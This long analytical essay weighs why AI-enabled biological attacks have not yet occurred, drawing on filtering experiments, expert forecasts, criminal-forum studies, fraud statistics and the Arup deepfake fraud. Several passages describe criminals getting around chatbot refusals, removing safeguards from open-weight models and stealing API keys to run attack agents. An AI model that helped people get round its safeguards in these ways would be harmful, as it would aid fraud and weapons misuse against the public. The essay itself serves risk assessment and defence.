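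These obstacles would hardly slow an organised group with a programmer and some money. They may matter more for the isolated novice described in many of the warnings. Somebody who needs AI to explain basic laboratory work may give up when a popular chatbot refuses to help. Safeguards would then have stopped that person, even though someone more skilled could have got around them.

The second premise therefore rules out the claim that safeguards stop everybody, but safeguards may still be one cause of the absence of attacks. We don't know how many people they stop, because nobody has published data on what people do after a chatbot refuses a dangerous biology request.

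### Safeguards that survive a download

The argument also depends on open-weight models having no safeguards once their refusals are removed. Developers are trying to change that by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that models never learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and Oxford, trained several models from scratch to test this. Their filter used a list of technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the total. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. In a gentler version, a second program reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

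The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, but no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still did badly after 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo other protections within a few hundred steps.

Even after filtering, the models could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood their strongest combination of attacks. They point out that a person who can already find the right information may not gain much from having a model read it. That is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about troubleshooting, where a novice may have the right paper and not understand it.

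It is also unclear whether the method works on the models that matter most. The experimental models had 6.9 billion parameters. Beam has about 73 times as many and was trained on about 43 times as much text, so it might infer some missing facts from related material.

Developers of the strongest open-weight models don't seem to have filtered as thoroughly. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology scores. Reflection AI removed sexual content and personal information from Beam's data, but postponed filtering tailored to particular harms until future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 on human pathogens.

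For now, filtering training data only slightly weakens the comparison between guarded and unguarded models. It will weaken the comparison more if filtering spreads and works at scale. If every strong open-weight model had filtered training data, a year without AI-enabled biological attacks would be evidence for safeguards, although it might look like evidence against them.

Testing before release is a bigger problem for the comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the altered model and concluded that it did not reach the High level in biology, which contributed to the decision to release the weights. Cautious developers therefore publish only models they consider too weak to be dangerous, so the absence of attacks with those models is weak evidence about what would happen if stronger ones lost their safeguards.

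Developers apply different standards. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as adding no material danger compared with similar open-weight models. OpenAI made the same comparison for gpt-oss and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests, but OpenAI also set an absolute limit. With only a relative standard, ten successive models could each be slightly more capable than the last and all be rated "Limited", even if the tenth were far more dangerous than the first.

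### How rare the warnings expect attacks to be

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how many attacks we should have expected by now. Several people have published estimates.

According to an informal estimate from mid-2025, open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would raise the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average. Assuming COVID-19 killed 30 million people, an added chance of 0.1 percentage points would cause an average of only 30,000 deaths a year. The two figures are therefore compatible only if the added chance is closer to 0.33 percentage points or some of the pandemics would be much deadlier than COVID-19.

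At 0.1% a year, the chance of two years without such a pandemic is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. At 0.33%, it is still 99.3%. A person who believed this warning would be almost certain that two years would pass without such a pandemic, even though they put expected deaths from the models at 100,000 a year.

GovAI estimates a 1.0% chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave slightly lower median estimates of 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it.

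The largest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities.

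The last column of the table below gives the number of quiet years it would take to exclude each estimate at 95% confidence.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance of two quiet years | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal estimate, added by open-weight models | 0.1% | 99.8% | 3,000 |
| GovAI, without AI's help | 0.15% | 99.7% | 2,000 |
| GovAI, with AI's help | 1.0% | 98% | 300 |
| GovAI, with AI's help, top of range | 13% | 76% | 22 |
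| GovAI's reviewers, with AI's help | 0.6% | 99% | 500 |
| GovAI's reviewers, with AI's help, top of range | 3.3% | 94% | 90 |
| Survey's median expert, at baseline | 0.3% | 99.4% | 1,000 |
| Survey's median expert, with new AI abilities | 1.5% | 97% | 200 |

These figures are judgements, and the experts' knowledge of AI had gaps. The survey asked about several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to surpass humans on that test until after 2030, although it already had, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh carried.

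It is also uncertain whether AI has passed GovAI's thresholds. The 2025 laboratory trial found no rise in the share of novices who completed the core tasks, whereas GovAI's threshold is a rise of ten percentage points. GovAI's lower estimate may therefore have been right for mid-2025 models and for the open-weight models that later matched them.

### What the quiet period excludes

The absence of attacks so far rules out frequent ones. At 95% confidence, eight months without an attack rule out rates above about 4.5 a year, and sixteen months rule out rates above about 2.3. Predictions of a series of epidemics soon after models this capable became free to download were wrong.

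GovAI's model helps show how little else we can exclude. GovAI estimates that about 980,000 people could engineer a virus and get past practical obstacles with AI's help, up from 89,000 without it, and that an attack would have a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic. To produce 4.5 epidemics a year, about 23 of those people would have to attack each year. GovAI's central estimate works out to about one attack every 19 years. If GovAI had underestimated people's motivation a hundredfold, there would be about one epidemic a year, and the chance of eight months without one would still be about even.

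Suppose the safeguard explanation is right, and unguarded models of this ability lead to epidemics at a rate of 1.5% a year. Eight months without an epidemic would then be 99% likely. They would be nearly 100% likely if a bottleneck or low demand prevents attacks, so the likelihood ratio against the safeguard explanation is only 1.01 to 1. For a ratio of 5 to 1, its supporters would have to have predicted about 2.4 epidemics a year, far more than any estimate in the table.

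The real ratio is probably even closer to 1, because biological work takes months. Someone who started in April 2026 with the first open-weight model to match the guarded ones might still be doing the laboratory work.

The argument should slowly grow stronger if open-weight models keep improving and more people try to misuse them. It is already a reasonable objection to the claim that safeguards on hosted models are the only thing preventing frequent attacks.

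### Observations that would say more

Laboratory trials can change these estimates much faster than waiting can. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

Suppose someone thinks the survey's 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the true yearly chance. Their average estimate is 0.90%, and two quiet years lower it to 0.89%. Halving it would take about 160 quiet years. One trial lasting a few months could raise the estimate by a similar amount.

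The most useful trial for this argument would give some novices an open-weight model without refusals, some a hosted model of similar ability with safeguards, and some only the internet. If the first group did much better than the second, we would know that safeguards withhold valuable help that a free download provides. If neither group with AI did better than the internet group, the safeguards would not be providing much protection, at least against novices. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

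Investigators could also learn a lot from failed plots. Suppose the police arrest someone who was trying to make a biological weapon, and find that the person switched to an open-weight model after a hosted one refused to help. A few such cases would show that safeguards affect what attackers do but don't stop the most determined. If investigators repeatedly found that people made no further attempt after a refusal, that would support the safeguard explanation much more strongly than a lack of attacks can.

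Such cases will be hard to find, because a person who runs a private copy leaves no record with an AI company.

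## What criminals seek and buy

Many criminals discuss their tools on forums that researchers can read. Researchers can use these forums to test the low-demand explanation, which predicts that buyers want help with fraud and theft but almost never with killing large numbers of people.

Criminals' interest in AI has grown a lot since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they buy and steal access to it. Low demand therefore can't explain why AI-run hacking took so long to spread. Criminal forums provide much less evidence about mass violence, because people who want to commit it have little reason to post there.

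### Three studies of forum posts

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied Dread, a large English-language forum on the anonymous Tor network. They started with its main fraud community and added eight others that members often mentioned there, on subjects such as hacking, stolen cards, forged documents and money laundering. They then searched 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions and found matches in only 1,102 (0.30%).

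That average hides a rise from 1.4 matches a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterwards, as well as big differences between communities. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches, and about 1% of its content mentioned AI. The bank-fraud and laundering communities had eight matches in almost 18,000 posts and comments. At the hacking community's rate, they would have had about 180. A word search misses anyone who used AI without naming it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI had not become a normal topic among people who move stolen money.

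*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study and uses a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts. The researchers selected 97,895 threads that started between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained terms such as "Claude", "LLM" or "prompt". An AI classifier marked 2,603 of these as about coding or hacking with AI. The researchers read those threads and 600 random ones, and found that about a fifth of the classifier's choices were irrelevant and that its more detailed labels were almost always wrong.

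Extending the sample to July 10, 2026 brought it to 175,290 threads. That is about 11,000 new threads a month, up from 2,600, though changes in the collection may account for some of the increase.

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) covered 21 forums, some of them invitation-only, from January to July 2025. Their search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163. They dropped threads about sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free tools, and classified the rest by hand.

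| Subject | Share of coded items |
|---|---|
| Getting around mainstream models' safeguards | 12.8% |
| Other criminal uses of mainstream models | 8.8% |
| Free or stolen subscriptions | 2.8% |
| AI products and services made for crime | 22.8% |
| Doubts and worries about AI | 17.6% |

The remaining items concerned new criminal uses, curiosity and learning. New uses seemed more promising in fraud than in malware.

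These percentages can't be compared with the 0.30% on Dread, which is the share of all fraud discussion that mentions AI. Dupont and colleagues measured what people discuss in conversations about AI. None of the three studies gives a share for violence.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

In 2023, sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. *Malla* (2024) recorded 25 listings for them on nine marketplaces and forums between April and October of that year. FraudGPT cost €90 a month and WormGPT €109, about five or six times the price of a ChatGPT subscription. Of the 45 malicious prompts in the sellers' advertisements and demonstrations, 35 were for harmful code and ten for phishing emails or websites. Sellers presumably advertised what they thought would sell, so the prompts are modest evidence that customers wanted help with theft.

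The high prices suggest that sellers expected people to pay extra for a model that would not refuse. But these were asking prices, and Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and very little evidence that the tools were useful to anyone. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The product ran on a small open-weight model that anyone could have used for free.

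Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024. Dupont and colleagues still found 27 of them in 2025, but 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced users warned others that several were scams.

Mainstream models largely replaced them. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal AI tools, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. From January 2026, Claude became a common coding tool on the forums, as it did in ordinary software companies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Anthropic's hosted coding tool for weeks at a time. Criminals also look for people who know how to use AI, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January to hire or partner with such specialists.

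Criminals mostly stopped using weak models that never refuse requests and switched to strong models that sometimes do. Much of their work is ordinary programming, website building and translation, which safeguards have no obvious reason to block. For these tasks, a more capable model is more useful to them than one that never refuses.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals also buy and sell accounts for mainstream models. In June 2025, one seller offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI plan for $80 each. The security company Sysdig found a marketplace that resold stolen access through Telegram and Discord, and Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports discounts of 40% to 60% there. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts that sometimes reached 70% to 90% on access that sellers obtained through fake sign-ups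 and stolen accounts.

Someone who pays $80 for a guarded model when open-weight models are free to download presumably gets something the free ones don't provide. That may be greater ability, and it may also be computing power, because the strongest open-weight models need expensive servers and a stolen account comes with use of the provider's.

Many buyers of resold model access may not be planning a crime. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers who pool access obtained by abusing free trials and sometimes with stolen cards. That market seems to be mostly in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models, so an ordinary programmer there would have good reason to use it.

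Amazon's evidence from November 2026 concerns attackers specifically. Between October 3 and November 5, its decoy servers captured requests from AI agents that were running attacks with ARTEX. According to a summary by Amazon's CJ Moses, the requests included the agents' operating memory, so Amazon could read about the campaigns they were part of. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the attackers were stealing access keys for AI models and using them to power their own agents. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the agents looked for the keys in poorly protected AI applications, which store them to reach a model provider.

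Each stolen key can therefore be used to search for the next one, and the company that owns it gets the bill. Using stolen keys also makes bans less useful, because the provider sees a legitimate customer's account. But the evidence comes from decoys, so it shows what the agents attempted, not how many real keys they obtained.

Thieves used a single API key stolen from METR for three weeks and consumed $600,000 of credits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A long run with Claude cost $85 in AISI's simulated network attack, so $600,000 would pay for about 7,000 such runs.

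Theft shows that criminals want access to AI, but it doesn't show which abilities they want. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who took 53 fake Amazon credentials from decoy servers in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to use Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. That would be an odd choice for someone who needed the best model available, but the thief may only have been testing whether the credentials worked. Providers could find out more by checking which models thieves use after the first few minutes, and whether they avoid the best-guarded ones.

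Prices could also help measure how well safeguards work. In 2023, one forum user charged $1 each for fake nude images of real women. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such services over time. The price should rise if safeguards improve, because fewer people can make the images themselves. Buyers will have little reason to pay if a popular model starts producing them freely.

### What criminals complain about

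Each explanation predicts a different pattern on the forums. The last column covers only crime for profit.

| Explanation | What forums should show | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | Little interest | Interest that has grown since late 2022 |
| Safeguard | Complaints about refusals | Many, especially after late 2024 |
| Not yet | Complaints about poor results | Many, especially from beginners |
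| Bottleneck | Interest without successful use | Little success in hacking up to July 2026, more in spam and romance fraud |

Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of most claims about AI and crime, but they found "compelling evidence" that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for beginners. After late 2024, forum users complained that ways around refusals were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where the old methods keep working, but found these models slower and less capable.

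Complaints about quality are also common. Dupont and colleagues classified 12.8% of items under getting around safeguards and 8.8% under scepticism about AI's value. These percentages imply about 250 items in total, or roughly 32 against 22, which is too close to show which problem mattered more. The two problems are also connected, because a criminal who can't get past a strong model's safeguards and settles for a weak model will complain about poor results that the safeguards caused.

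Some of the failures were basic. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. But the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it left the victim's data unrecoverable, so the victim had no reason to pay. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that some criminals got substandard tools from AI, while sophisticated ones built highly effective attack platforms.

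There is also some evidence of a bottleneck. Beginners could get ready-made attack scripts before chatbots existed, so help with code did not remove their main obstacle. In 2026, forum users often announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had not transformed hacking, and their main advice was "don't panic". Their data end on July 10, 2026, around the time of ARTEX's release. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described a shift towards largely automated attacks, with campaigns against several critical sectors since at least October. Forum posts contained little sign of this shift, partly because state espionage groups don't discuss their plans there. The lack of successful use on the forums is therefore weak evidence of what criminals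 will be able to do even three months later.

The low-demand explanation fails for crime committed for profit. The not-yet explanation fits hacking best, because people were interested for years, complained about the results and then succeeded once better tools arrived. Safeguards probably delayed some of them, mostly beginners, but the forum evidence doesn't show for how long.

### Why would-be mass killers are missing

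Low demand for mass-casualty violence remains plausible, but the forum studies provide little evidence for it. The researchers chose forums where people discuss fraud and hacking, and didn't look for people who wanted to kill. Dupont and colleagues searched for malicious uses of AI, which could have turned up discussions of weapons, but none of the themes they describe concerns weapons. Still, someone planning a massacre would gain nothing by telling a forum full of fraudsters, and moderators would have good reason to delete a post that might attract the police.

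Even a thorough search would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose researchers had investigated all 50,761 accounts in the Dread study and found nobody who wanted to cause mass deaths. By the rule of three, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the share of such people was below about 1 in 17,000. A million forum users could still include up to about 59 of them.

Boasting, fraud and secrecy among criminals distort the evidence about demand in both directions. Sellers exaggerate what their tools can do, and since January 2026 more of them have taken money for Claude access they don't have. Some apparent customers are undercover police or security researchers. But successful criminals may say nothing in public or use private channels.

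Hughes and colleagues reply that if many criminals had found a valuable use for AI, somebody would be selling guides and tools for it on the open forums. This is a good argument about fraud, where those guides and tools would have thousands of potential customers. It doesn't work for mass killing, because a person who found a way to do it would have few customers and probably wouldn't look for any.

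Sales of AI access don't reveal much about violence either. A buyer doesn't have to tell the seller what the account is for, so a purchase by someone planning an attack would look the same as one by someone planning to send phishing emails.

Suppose these studies had a 99% chance of finding no discussion of mass-casualty weapons if almost nobody wants to use them, and a 95% chance if ten times as many people do. The absence of such discussion would then favour low demand by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04.

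Records from a chatbot service without safeguards would be much better evidence. If the police seized the servers of a WormGPT-style business, they could see what its customers had asked for in private, after paying to avoid refusals. If 100,000 customers had made no serious requests about mass-casualty weapons, that would support the low-demand explanation far more strongly than the forum studies do. If there were a few dozen such requests, investigators would know whom to look for and could check whether those people had tried to go any further.

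## AI-enabled fraud compared with mass-casualty attacks

Fraud victims report their losses to banks and the police, so there are official figures for how often they think AI was involved. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. No AI-enabled mass-casualty attack became public that year, and none has since.

This contrast fits the bottleneck explanation, because a fraudster needs no laboratory, dangerous materials or means of delivery. It could also result from other differences between fraud and mass killing, including motive, reward and safeguards. Comparisons between more similar crimes are more useful, though few good ones exist.

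### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints about internet crime and $20.9 billion in losses. Complaints labeled as AI-related make up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses. The FBI applies this label whenever a complaint mentions AI, so the count includes people who wrongly blame AI and leaves out those who didn't notice its use.

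| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
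| Phishing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

These shares probably depend on how easily victims can notice AI. Chatbots are good at writing emails, yet very few phishing complaints mention AI, perhaps because readers can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a message. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment is easier to recognise as AI afterwards. The FBI reports that investment complaints mentioning AI account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That is plausible, but the gap could also mean that most investment scams did not use AI.

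The FBI did not record mentions of AI before 2025, so its figures don't show a trend in AI-enabled fraud. Such fraud has almost certainly grown, since the tools barely existed a few years ago, but it is hard to say how fast. Total reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and nobody knows how much AI contributed.

British banks measure their losses more carefully. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, puts payment fraud at £1.28 billion in 2025. That is 4% more than in 2024 but slightly less than in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The association sorts losses by type of scam, not by whether the criminals used AI.

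Losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021, and losses to those posing as police or bank staff were the lowest since 2020. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams all reached record highs, together rising 35% to £437 million. If cloned voices and faces had made impersonation much easier, we might expect the biggest increases to have been in scams that depend on it.

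Better defences may explain the difference. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, which can expose an impostor but doesn't help when the victim intends to pay the scammer. AI could therefore have made impersonation more convincing even as losses fell. Some of the record investment losses also come from scams that began years earlier, because victims can take that long to realise what has happened.

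The Hong Kong police have even less data. The government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* says that the police began keeping separate figures in 2023 and had received three deepfake cases by the end of May 2024. The legislator who asked for the figures cited a study that found a tenfold rise in such scams within a year. The government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content*, from July 2026, says that the police do not record how many of 2,143 recent blackmail cases involved AI.

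### Estimates and forecasts

Some estimates of scam losses are much higher than the official figures. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) cites a record $15.9 billion in reported losses, along with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Complaints |
| The part that mentions AI | $0.9 billion | Complaints |
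| British payment fraud, 2025 | £1.28 billion | Bank records, not separated by use of AI |
| Global fraud losses, 2025 | $442 billion | Estimate |
| AI-enabled fraud by 2027 | $40 billion | Forecast |

The global figure comes from INTERPOL, which called it "one estimate" and warned of significant under-reporting, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The forecast comes from the consultancy Deloitte and is cited in a ThePrint article about deepfakes. The forecast is about 45 times the AI-related losses in the FBI's data and nearly twice the losses from all internet crime in the same data. Under-reporting could account for some of that gap, but a forecast isn't evidence of past losses.

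INTERPOL (2026) also says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The figure may come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis found scam operations with traceable links to AI vendors took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. That ratio is also about 4.5, but it compares revenue, not profit. Higher revenue could also be a cause of AI use rather than a result, since large operations can more easily afford AI tools.

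The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the operations with AI links produced 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. They had nine times as many transfers a day but only 4.5 times the revenue. If both kinds of operation lasted equally long, the average transfer to those with AI links was half the size.

The FBI's data show a similar pattern. Investment complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $145,000, only 24% more than other investment complaints. In romance and technical support scams, the average loss was about a quarter lower when the complaint mentioned AI. If AI is helping fraudsters, it seems to help mostly by letting them work on more victims at once. A person no longer has to write every message in a conversation that lasts for weeks, possibly in a foreign language.

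### The Arup fraud, step by step

In January 2024, fraudsters used a fake video meeting to steal HK$200 million (about US$26 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The police have described the case in unusual detail, so we can see which parts of the work AI did.

1. **Collecting material.** The fraudsters downloaded public video and audio of the people they planned to impersonate. HKFP (2024) reports that they found it on YouTube.
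2. **Making contact.** In mid-January, an employee in the finance department received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It said that he had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post.
3. **Winning trust.** The employee had doubts, but they faded when he joined a video meeting and saw the financial officer and several colleagues, as China Daily (2024) describes. Everyone else in the meeting was fake.
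4. **Avoiding questions.** The fraudsters had recorded the video in advance, so the fake colleagues couldn't answer him. The fraudsters made an excuse and ended the meeting quickly.
5. **Getting the money.** They sent further instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*.

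The police attribute only the fake video and voices to AI. The fraudsters could also have used a chatbot to write the messages, but this isn't in the public accounts. The fraudsters still had to choose a target, arrange bank accounts and invent a reason for secrecy. AI took over one task, though probably an important one, since the meeting overcame the employee's doubts.

That task did not need an especially capable model. In the World Economic Forum interview *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, describes trying to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software after the fraud. It took him about 45 minutes, and he found the result surprising but not very convincing. The fraudsters did not break into any of Arup's systems, and Greig calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering".

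The fraudsters also didn't need every attempt to succeed. They told other employees to attend meetings too, and needed only one person to believe them. If everyone had refused, they could have changed the story and tried another company.

Frauds like this one seem to be uncommon, or victims rarely report them as AI-related. In 2025, losses in business email compromise complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI totaled $30 million, slightly more than Arup lost in one week. INTERPOL says AI agents can now plan and carry out a whole fraud campaign. Europol, the European police agency, is more cautious. According to a summary by Cornelia Riehle, it reports that generative AI already makes scams more convincing and expects autonomous systems to automate parts of the process.

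### Seven differences at once

Fraud and mass killing differ in at least six ways besides the physical work involved, which weakens the argument for a physical bottleneck.

| | AI-enabled fraud | AI-enabled mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money | Ideology, revenge or despair |
| Number of offenders | Hundreds of thousands in scam centres alone | Probably very few |
| Reward | Often thousands of dollars per victim | No money, and a high risk of death or prison |
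| Reliability needed | Most attempts can fail | One long project has to work |
| Safeguards | Weak, because requests resemble ordinary office work | Strictest on biology, at least on some hosted models |
| Physical steps | Few, and mostly easy | Laboratory work, materials and delivery |
| Learning from failure | Fast and cheap | Slow, expensive and likely to attract attention |

The difference in the number of offenders could alone explain the contrast. Suppose 300,000 people commit fraud and 30 want to cause mass deaths, and each year AI enables 1% of each group to succeed. There would be 3,000 successful frauds a year but only about one mass-casualty attack every three years, even if mass killing were no harder than fraud. INTERPOL's estimate of the number of people in scam centres includes many whom traffickers force to work there, so fraud can grow without many more people wanting to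 commit it.

Safeguards would also produce this contrast. A request for a persuasive message to an investor looks much the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a salesperson, so developers can't block such requests as strictly as they block questions about pathogens without losing many honest customers.

The not-yet explanation also fits. Faking a face in a recorded video is far easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work, so we would expect AI to become useful for fraud first.

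Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the contrast was 95% likely under both the bottleneck and low-demand explanations, 90% likely under safeguards and 80% likely under not-yet. Someone who initially gave each explanation a 25% probability would end with 26% on the bottleneck, 26% on low demand, 25% on safeguards and 22% on not-yet. The contrast is real, but it is only weak evidence about its cause.

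### Comparisons between more similar crimes

In Britain, lost-and-stolen card fraud and remote purchase fraud have the same motive, but the first requires getting hold of a card, while the second requires only the card's details. Between 2022 and 2025, remote purchase cases rose by 44% and lost-and-stolen cases by 12%, as we might expect if AI helps most when there is no physical step. But the value of losses rose less for remote purchases (7%) than for lost and stolen cards (10%). UK Finance links the growth in remote purchase cases to criminals tricking customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which they can do with or without AI. The comparison therefore gives the bottleneck explanation little support.

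Some profitable frauds do have a physical step. In gold courier scams, criminals persuade a victim over the phone or online to hand over cash or precious metals, then send someone to collect them. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $312 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. That is about 20 times the average for all internet crime. Criminals will evidently arrange a risky meeting in person if the reward is large enough. But collecting a parcel takes no special skill, so these scams aren't evidence of whether difficult laboratory work stops people.

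Illegal drugs are closer to weapons in this respect, because making synthetic drugs takes chemistry, materials and a way to deliver the product. These physical steps don't prevent the trade. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes Archetyp Market, an online drug market that allowed sales of fentanyl and had handled at least €250 million in transactions before police closed it in June 2025.

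Drug production could also help test whether AI removes the need for laboratory skill. When police raid a drug laboratory, they could record how much training the operators had and whether they relied on a chatbot. If untrained people were using AI to run laboratories that once needed a chemist, the bottleneck explanation would look weaker for chemical weapons, and perhaps slightly weaker for biological ones. If AI had spread through drug sales but not production, the explanation would look stronger, because sales and production share a motive and much of the same criminal organisation.

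The best comparison for judging safeguards is between fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is also a digital crime with many willing offenders. Mainstream developers try much harder to block sexual images of children than to block sales scripts, yet Europol reports that production of this material is rising. Offenders mostly use altered open-weight image generators. Strict safeguards on hosted models therefore did not prevent this crime once offenders could get capable tools without safeguards. The safeguards may have reduced it, but we don't know by how much.

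This weakens the argument that refusals alone would stop mass-casualty attacks if many people wanted to carry them out and open-weight models were capable enough. It does not show whether either condition is true.

Harassment seldom earns the offender anything, but 3.5% of harassment and stalking complaints to the FBI mention AI, a higher share than for romance scams or extortion. People who want to hurt someone will therefore use AI even when they can't profit from it. However, a fake image of the victim is easy to notice, which may raise the reported share, and wanting to torment one person is very different from wanting to kill thousands.

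Comparing two crimes by the same people would avoid some of these problems. INTERPOL says that terrorist groups in parts of Africa fund themselves through fraud, especially cryptocurrency scams. These groups are willing to kill and have experience with digital crime, but they are not known for biological attacks. They may find such attacks too difficult, or they may prefer guns and explosives. If there were evidence that such a group had used AI successfully for fraud, then tried to make a biological weapon and failed in the laboratory, it would support the bottleneck explanation much more strongly than national fraud totals can.

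### What the fraud evidence rules out

The fraud evidence shows that criminals do adopt AI. Even if nine in ten of the AI-related complaints the FBI received in one year were mistaken, more than 2,200 would remain. Some criminals adopted it early. Hong Kong police arrested nine people over a scheme that began in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for loans.

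AI-enabled fraud also rules out the broadest version of the safeguard explanation, that developers' controls prevent serious criminal use of AI generally. The narrower version, that these controls prevent the use of AI for biological weapons, could still be true. Fraud also rules out the broadest not-yet explanation, that AI is still too weak to help with any serious crime. In early 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now, criminals used a recorded deepfake video to defraud Arup of US$26 million.

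The evidence shows much less clearly how quickly a new capability leads to harm. Fraudsters already had victims, scripts, bank accounts and ways to launder money, so a tool that improved one step could increase their income almost immediately. People who want to make a biological weapon usually have no working operation to improve, so equally good help with one step might have no visible effect.

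## People caught using AI to plan violence or develop weapons

When the police or an AI company catch someone misusing a chatbot, they can often read what that person asked, which is better evidence of motive than forum posts or fraud totals. The public cases so far involve scientists doing research that could be dangerous, a group designing missiles, and attackers who asked about explosives. There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone using AI to prepare a biological attack meant to kill many people.

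### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes the report is the first in which a company has published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

All five biology cases involve working scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim they intended harm.

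| Research | Claude's contribution | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | Editing research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
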